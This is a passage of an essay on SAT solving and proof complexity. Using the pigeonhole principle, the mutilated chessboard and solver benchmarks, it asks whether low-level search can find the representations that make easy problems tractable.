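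Each replacement covers exactly the same squares as the original pattern. If the board can be tiled at all, it can be tiled without these patterns, and a proof in the propagation-redundancy system PR can exclude them everywhere. This takes on the order of n³ clauses for an n-by-n board, after which an ordinary SAT solver finishes quickly. In the 2018 SAT Competition, no solver refuted the boards of size 19 or 20 within 5,000 seconds. With the new argument, producing a proof for a 50-by-50 board took about a second.

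The idea came from proofs by the solver Lingeling, which Heule and colleagues had modified to search for PR clauses. They noticed some very short ones in those proofs. They conclude that the key to such problems is "not to simulate human thinking" but to let computers find short arguments of their own. However, the modified Lingeling was not good at mutilated chessboards. People recognized which of its clauses mattered and wrote a separate program to generate them all. The discovery took both the solver and people, so it counts against the claim that low-level search never finds useful structure, but it doesn't show that the solver could have solved the problem alone.

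#### Counting modulo 3

*Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver* (2021) describes a later solver that scans the board column by column without reformulating the problem. It stores the possible arrangements in binary decision diagrams and defines new variables for them in its proof. *Apply All, Prove Once* (Bryant, Battleman and Heule, 2026) reports that this method solved boards up to size 128. By contrast, the CDCL solver Kissat's proof for a 20-by-20 board has more than 65 million clauses.

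Bryant and colleagues combined the column scan with a little arithmetic. The left column lacks a white corner, so among the dominoes that cross from it into the next column, one more must start on black than on white. The same surplus carries through every later column. But the right column also lacks a white corner, so filling it would require a surplus of one white instead. The surplus would therefore have to be both +1 and −1. Counting modulo 2 would miss this contradiction because +1 and −1 are equal modulo 2, but counting modulo 3 detects it and needs very few new variables.

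They also let a proof include a lemma once, with placeholders for its variables, and apply it to many parts of the board. A separate program turns the result back into an ordinary DRAT proof without repeating the lemma's proof for each use. For boards of size 380 or more, the proof has fewer clauses than the formula it refutes. Checking now limits the board size, because the existing tools become impractically slow beyond about size 420.

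This shows that McCarthy's problem is no longer hard for clause-based proofs if they can use new definitions. But people designed the counters and chose the lemmas. Bryant and colleagues suggest that a CDCL solver could extract lemmas itself by looking for repeated patterns of clauses, but leave this to future research.

### Do people grasp these truths at once?

Most people accept the principle immediately when it is stated in terms of pigeons and holes, but they often miss it in other settings. Mercier, Politzer and Sperber (2017), in *What causes failure to apply the Pigeonhole Principle in simple reasoning problems?*, told people about a city of 220,000 inhabitants, none with more than 170,000 hairs on their head. It follows that at least two inhabitants have exactly the same number of hairs, but many participants thought this was merely likely. They did better with smaller numbers, and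 better still when the experimenters presented the numbers differently, so the form of a problem affects people as well as solvers.

Whether people solve the mutilated chessboard also depends on what they already know. In the experiments of *When the Solution Is on the Doorstep* (2019), chess players solved it more often than other people and reported less of an "aha" experience. They did no better on an unrelated insight problem about eight coins. Their advantage came from knowing the colors of the squares, the concept McCarthy's provers lacked.

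People do even worse when a larger problem hides the shortage of holes. Suppose six pigeons may use only these holes:

| Pigeon | Permitted holes |
|---|---|
| A | 2, 5 |
| B | 1, 3, 6 |
| C | 2, 4 |
| D | 4, 5 |
| E | 2, 4, 5 |
| F | 1, 3 |

There are six holes, so comparing the totals shows nothing wrong. The pigeons still don't fit, because four of them, A, C, D and E, can use only holes 2, 4 and 5. If there were a thousand pigeons, and forty of them could use only the same thirty-nine holes, hardly anyone would see the problem by looking at the list.

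#### A quick method that nobody would call intelligent

A matching algorithm finds such a group mechanically. It places one pigeon at a time, and if all of that pigeon's permitted holes are full, it checks whether moving other pigeons would free one. In the example, A takes hole 2, B takes 1, C takes 4 and D takes 5. E's three permitted holes are then full, occupied by A, C and D. A could move only to D's hole, C only to A's and D only to C's, so no chain of moves reaches an empty hole. The algorithm stops, and the pigeons it has reached, A, C, D and E, are the group that does not fit.

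For n+1 pigeons and n holes, this takes at most on the order of n³ steps, even when the lists have no symmetry. With a thousand pigeons and five permitted holes each, it takes a few million steps, well under a second on an ordinary computer.

Solving the pigeonhole problem quickly is poor evidence of intelligence, since the algorithm that does so can only match things to other things. Failing to do so is also poor evidence against intelligence, since a person may fail where the algorithm succeeds. Aaronson similarly notes that matching in general graphs has a polynomial-time algorithm, but for sophisticated reasons, and that it is unclear whether an unaided person can solve all such problems efficiently.

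A solver could settle the pigeonhole formula with ordinary linear programming, but only after someone has written the limit for each hole as a single inequality. With only the original "not both" conditions, linear programming finds no contradiction, because fractional values satisfy them. The matching algorithm likewise must be given which variables stand for which pigeons and holes. In both cases, recovering the structure from the clauses is a separate task.

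### Searching in a language and searching for one

Haken's bound applies to people as well as solvers, so a mathematician who had to refute PHP(1000) in resolution would need as many lines as a program. People find the problem easy because they are allowed to count and because they prove a single statement for all n. If a person may count and a program may not, the difference in their performance reflects the rules more than their abilities.

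The restriction to one language matters more than whether the search is "blind". A search of a kind Leonid Levin described in 1973 runs every possible program, giving each one a share of the time that halves with every extra bit of length, and stops when some program prints a refutation that a checker accepts. This search is blind, in that it has nothing about pigeons, counting or symmetry built into it. Some fixed program prints Cook's short extended-resolution proof for any n. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the search ends within about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times the program's own running time, which is polynomial in n. At 25,000 holes, the search would already take fewer steps than the shortest resolution refutation has lines.

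Nobody could run this search, since the factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰¹. But that factor does not grow with the number of holes, n. The search has to find the right program only once and can then use it for every n, whereas a resolution solver needs exponentially more steps as n increases. So the exponential growth in n comes from searching in the wrong language, and searching for a better one replaces that growth with a fixed amount of computation, which may be enormous.

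It is unclear how far better methods can reduce that computation, but one approach is to build solvers that define new variables. A reader's comment on Aaronson's *Introducing some British people to P vs. NP* quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth as suggesting that the next breakthrough in SAT solving might come from "variable learning". CDCL solvers learn new clauses, and Knuth's idea is that they might also find good ways to add variables. Extended resolution allows this, but published experiments don't show any existing solver doing it well enough to rediscover Cook's definitions in general.

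#### Training a neural network

Training a neural network is also a low-level search, in that none of its steps refers to a pigeon, a total or a symmetry. The network starts with random numerical weights. For each batch of examples, the training program measures the network's error, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect that error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it.

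However, this process searches a space of programs. A simple artificial neuron adds up its weighted inputs and compares the sum with a threshold. If its inputs show which pigeons are in hole 1, and each input has weight 1, a threshold of 1.5 detects whether the hole holds more than one pigeon. PHP(n) uses n(n+1)/2 separate clauses to express the same condition. The space that training searches therefore includes programs that count, although nobody has told the network to count.

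A suitable network may exist even if training cannot find it. For example, small networks can compute whether an odd number of inputs in some hidden group are on, but standard training often fails to find the group when it is large. In a footnote, Aaronson credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with the more general worry that an efficient program that passes for a human might exist but take exponential resources to find. If so, low-level search would never reach general intelligence, even though it could represent it.

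Two facts are evidence against the possibility Kalai raises. First, natural selection varied DNA sequences without any concept of number and eventually produced animals that can count. This took billions of years and an unknown amount of what one might call computation, so it shows that such a search can succeed, but not that it can do so quickly or with little computation. Second, language models, which come from ordinary training, have already written counting solvers for pigeonhole formulas. Their training data presumably included the counting argument, so this is better evidence that training can pass on a known argument than that it can discover a new one.

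### What remains of the argument

None of these objections refutes the narrower claim that a program that can never change its representation will be unable to solve some easy problems at any realistic speed. For example, a computer doing a million steps a second would need more than 23,000 years to write out Dantchev's resolution refutation for 50 holes. A computer a billion times faster would finish in about 12 minutes, but would need around 100 billion years for 100 holes. Doubling a computer's speed lets it handle only about one more hole in the same time.

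The difficulty also appears inside other problems. Bryant and colleagues studied coloring the squares of an n-by-n board with n colors so that no queen could move between two squares of the same color. The n squares in each row all need different colors, so every row must contain every color. This follows from the pigeonhole principle, but a CDCL solver cannot derive it quickly from the clauses. The table shows how long the solver CaDiCaL took to prove that no such coloring exists, with symmetry breaking in every case. The added clauses require each color to occur in every row, every column and both long diagonals.

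| Board | Added clauses | Time without them | Time with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 by 8 | 144 | 5.7 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| 9 by 9 | 180 | 801 seconds | 0.26 seconds |
| 10 by 10 | 220 | more than an hour | 12.5 seconds |

The original 10-by-10 formula has 19,300 clauses, so adding about one percent more turned failure into success. Lacking one concept can evidently slow a search more than any plausible improvement in hardware would speed it up.

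A defender of the original argument can add that people supplied the concept here too, as they supplied the modulo-3 counters, the templates in solvers that add variables, and the training texts of language models. If low-level search could find representations on its own, one would expect more examples by now.

A critic can reply that this history reflects what engineers have chosen to automate. Designers usually add a known method by hand because that is easier than making a program rediscover it. In at least one case, the domino patterns in Lingeling's proofs, a search produced something its designers had not thought of. There is also evidence that a fixed language is often good enough. Buss and Nordström write that most SAT solvers are general-purpose programs that do not seem to exploit the special properties of a problem, yet they succeed on large practical formulas far more often than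 one would expect from theory. Researchers have no good explanation for this.

The critic has the stronger argument about the general conclusion. The defender's evidence supports the claim that finding a representation often takes the most computation, but not that search cannot find one. The amount of computation needed to find a representation still matters, but the theorems about resolution do not measure it because they start from a language that someone has already chosen.

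### What would a proof of P = NP change?

The connection between proof search and intelligence goes back to Kurt Gödel's 1956 letter to John von Neumann. As Aaronson describes it, the letter concerned the problem of deciding whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most n symbols in a given formal system. A program can try all 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but this is hopeless even for n = 1,000. Gödel noted that a machine that solved the problem in time proportional to n or n² would have "consequences of the greatest magnitude". It could replace a mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. Whether the problem can be solved in time proportional to some fixed power of n is the P versus NP question.

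If P = NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could decide every CNF formula, however badly encoded. It could also find short proofs in extended resolution, or in a formal system for set theory, whenever they exist. A fixed input language would then no longer make a problem exponentially hard, which would undermine even the narrower claim.

Even if someone found a polynomial-time algorithm for SAT, every resolution refutation of PHP(n) would still be exponentially long, by Haken's theorem. A CDCL solver limited to resolution would be as slow on PHP(n) as before, and the new algorithm would have to work in some other way. The algorithm might also be impractical. Aaronson notes that an algorithm taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps counts as polynomial, although no one could run it. Someone or something would still have to decide which questions to ask and which axioms to accept.

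A proof that P ≠ NP would not support the argument either. It would mean that no algorithm solves every formula in polynomial time, but the pigeonhole formula is not one of the hard cases. Aaronson emphasizes that problems complexity theorists call intractable are generally at least as hard for people as for computers. Computers are clearly better at factoring large numbers, for example. A limit that applies to both people and machines cannot show that people have an ability that machines lack.

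Such a proof would also have to rule out every possible algorithm, not just those that produce resolution proofs. Claude Shannon used a relative of the pigeonhole principle to show that most computational problems are hard. There are far more problems than small circuits, so most problems have no small circuit. But Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that researchers had tried for decades to prove that specific problems are hard, without success. The proof of VP ≠ VNP in 2026 showed that the permanent is hard to compute, though only for circuits built from additions and multiplications.

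### What would a lower bound for Frege systems change?

A superpolynomial lower bound for Frege systems would extend premise 2 to a much richer language, in which each line of a proof can be any propositional formula. Some true propositional statements would then have no short proofs even in that language. The pigeonhole principle would not be among them, because Buss's counting proof has polynomial size. A bound for extended Frege would also apply to proofs that introduce new definitions, including the DRAT proofs that SAT solvers produce.

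Neither bound would settle P versus NP. Showing that NP is not closed under complement would imply P ≠ NP, but by Cook and Reckhow's theorem this requires a superpolynomial lower bound for every propositional proof system, not just these two. The effect on premise 3 would depend on which statements turned out to be hard. If people could not see why those statements were true either, the bound would not show that people have an advantage. If people had a short proof, it would have to be in a stronger system, such as set theory, and a program can search for proofs in that system too.
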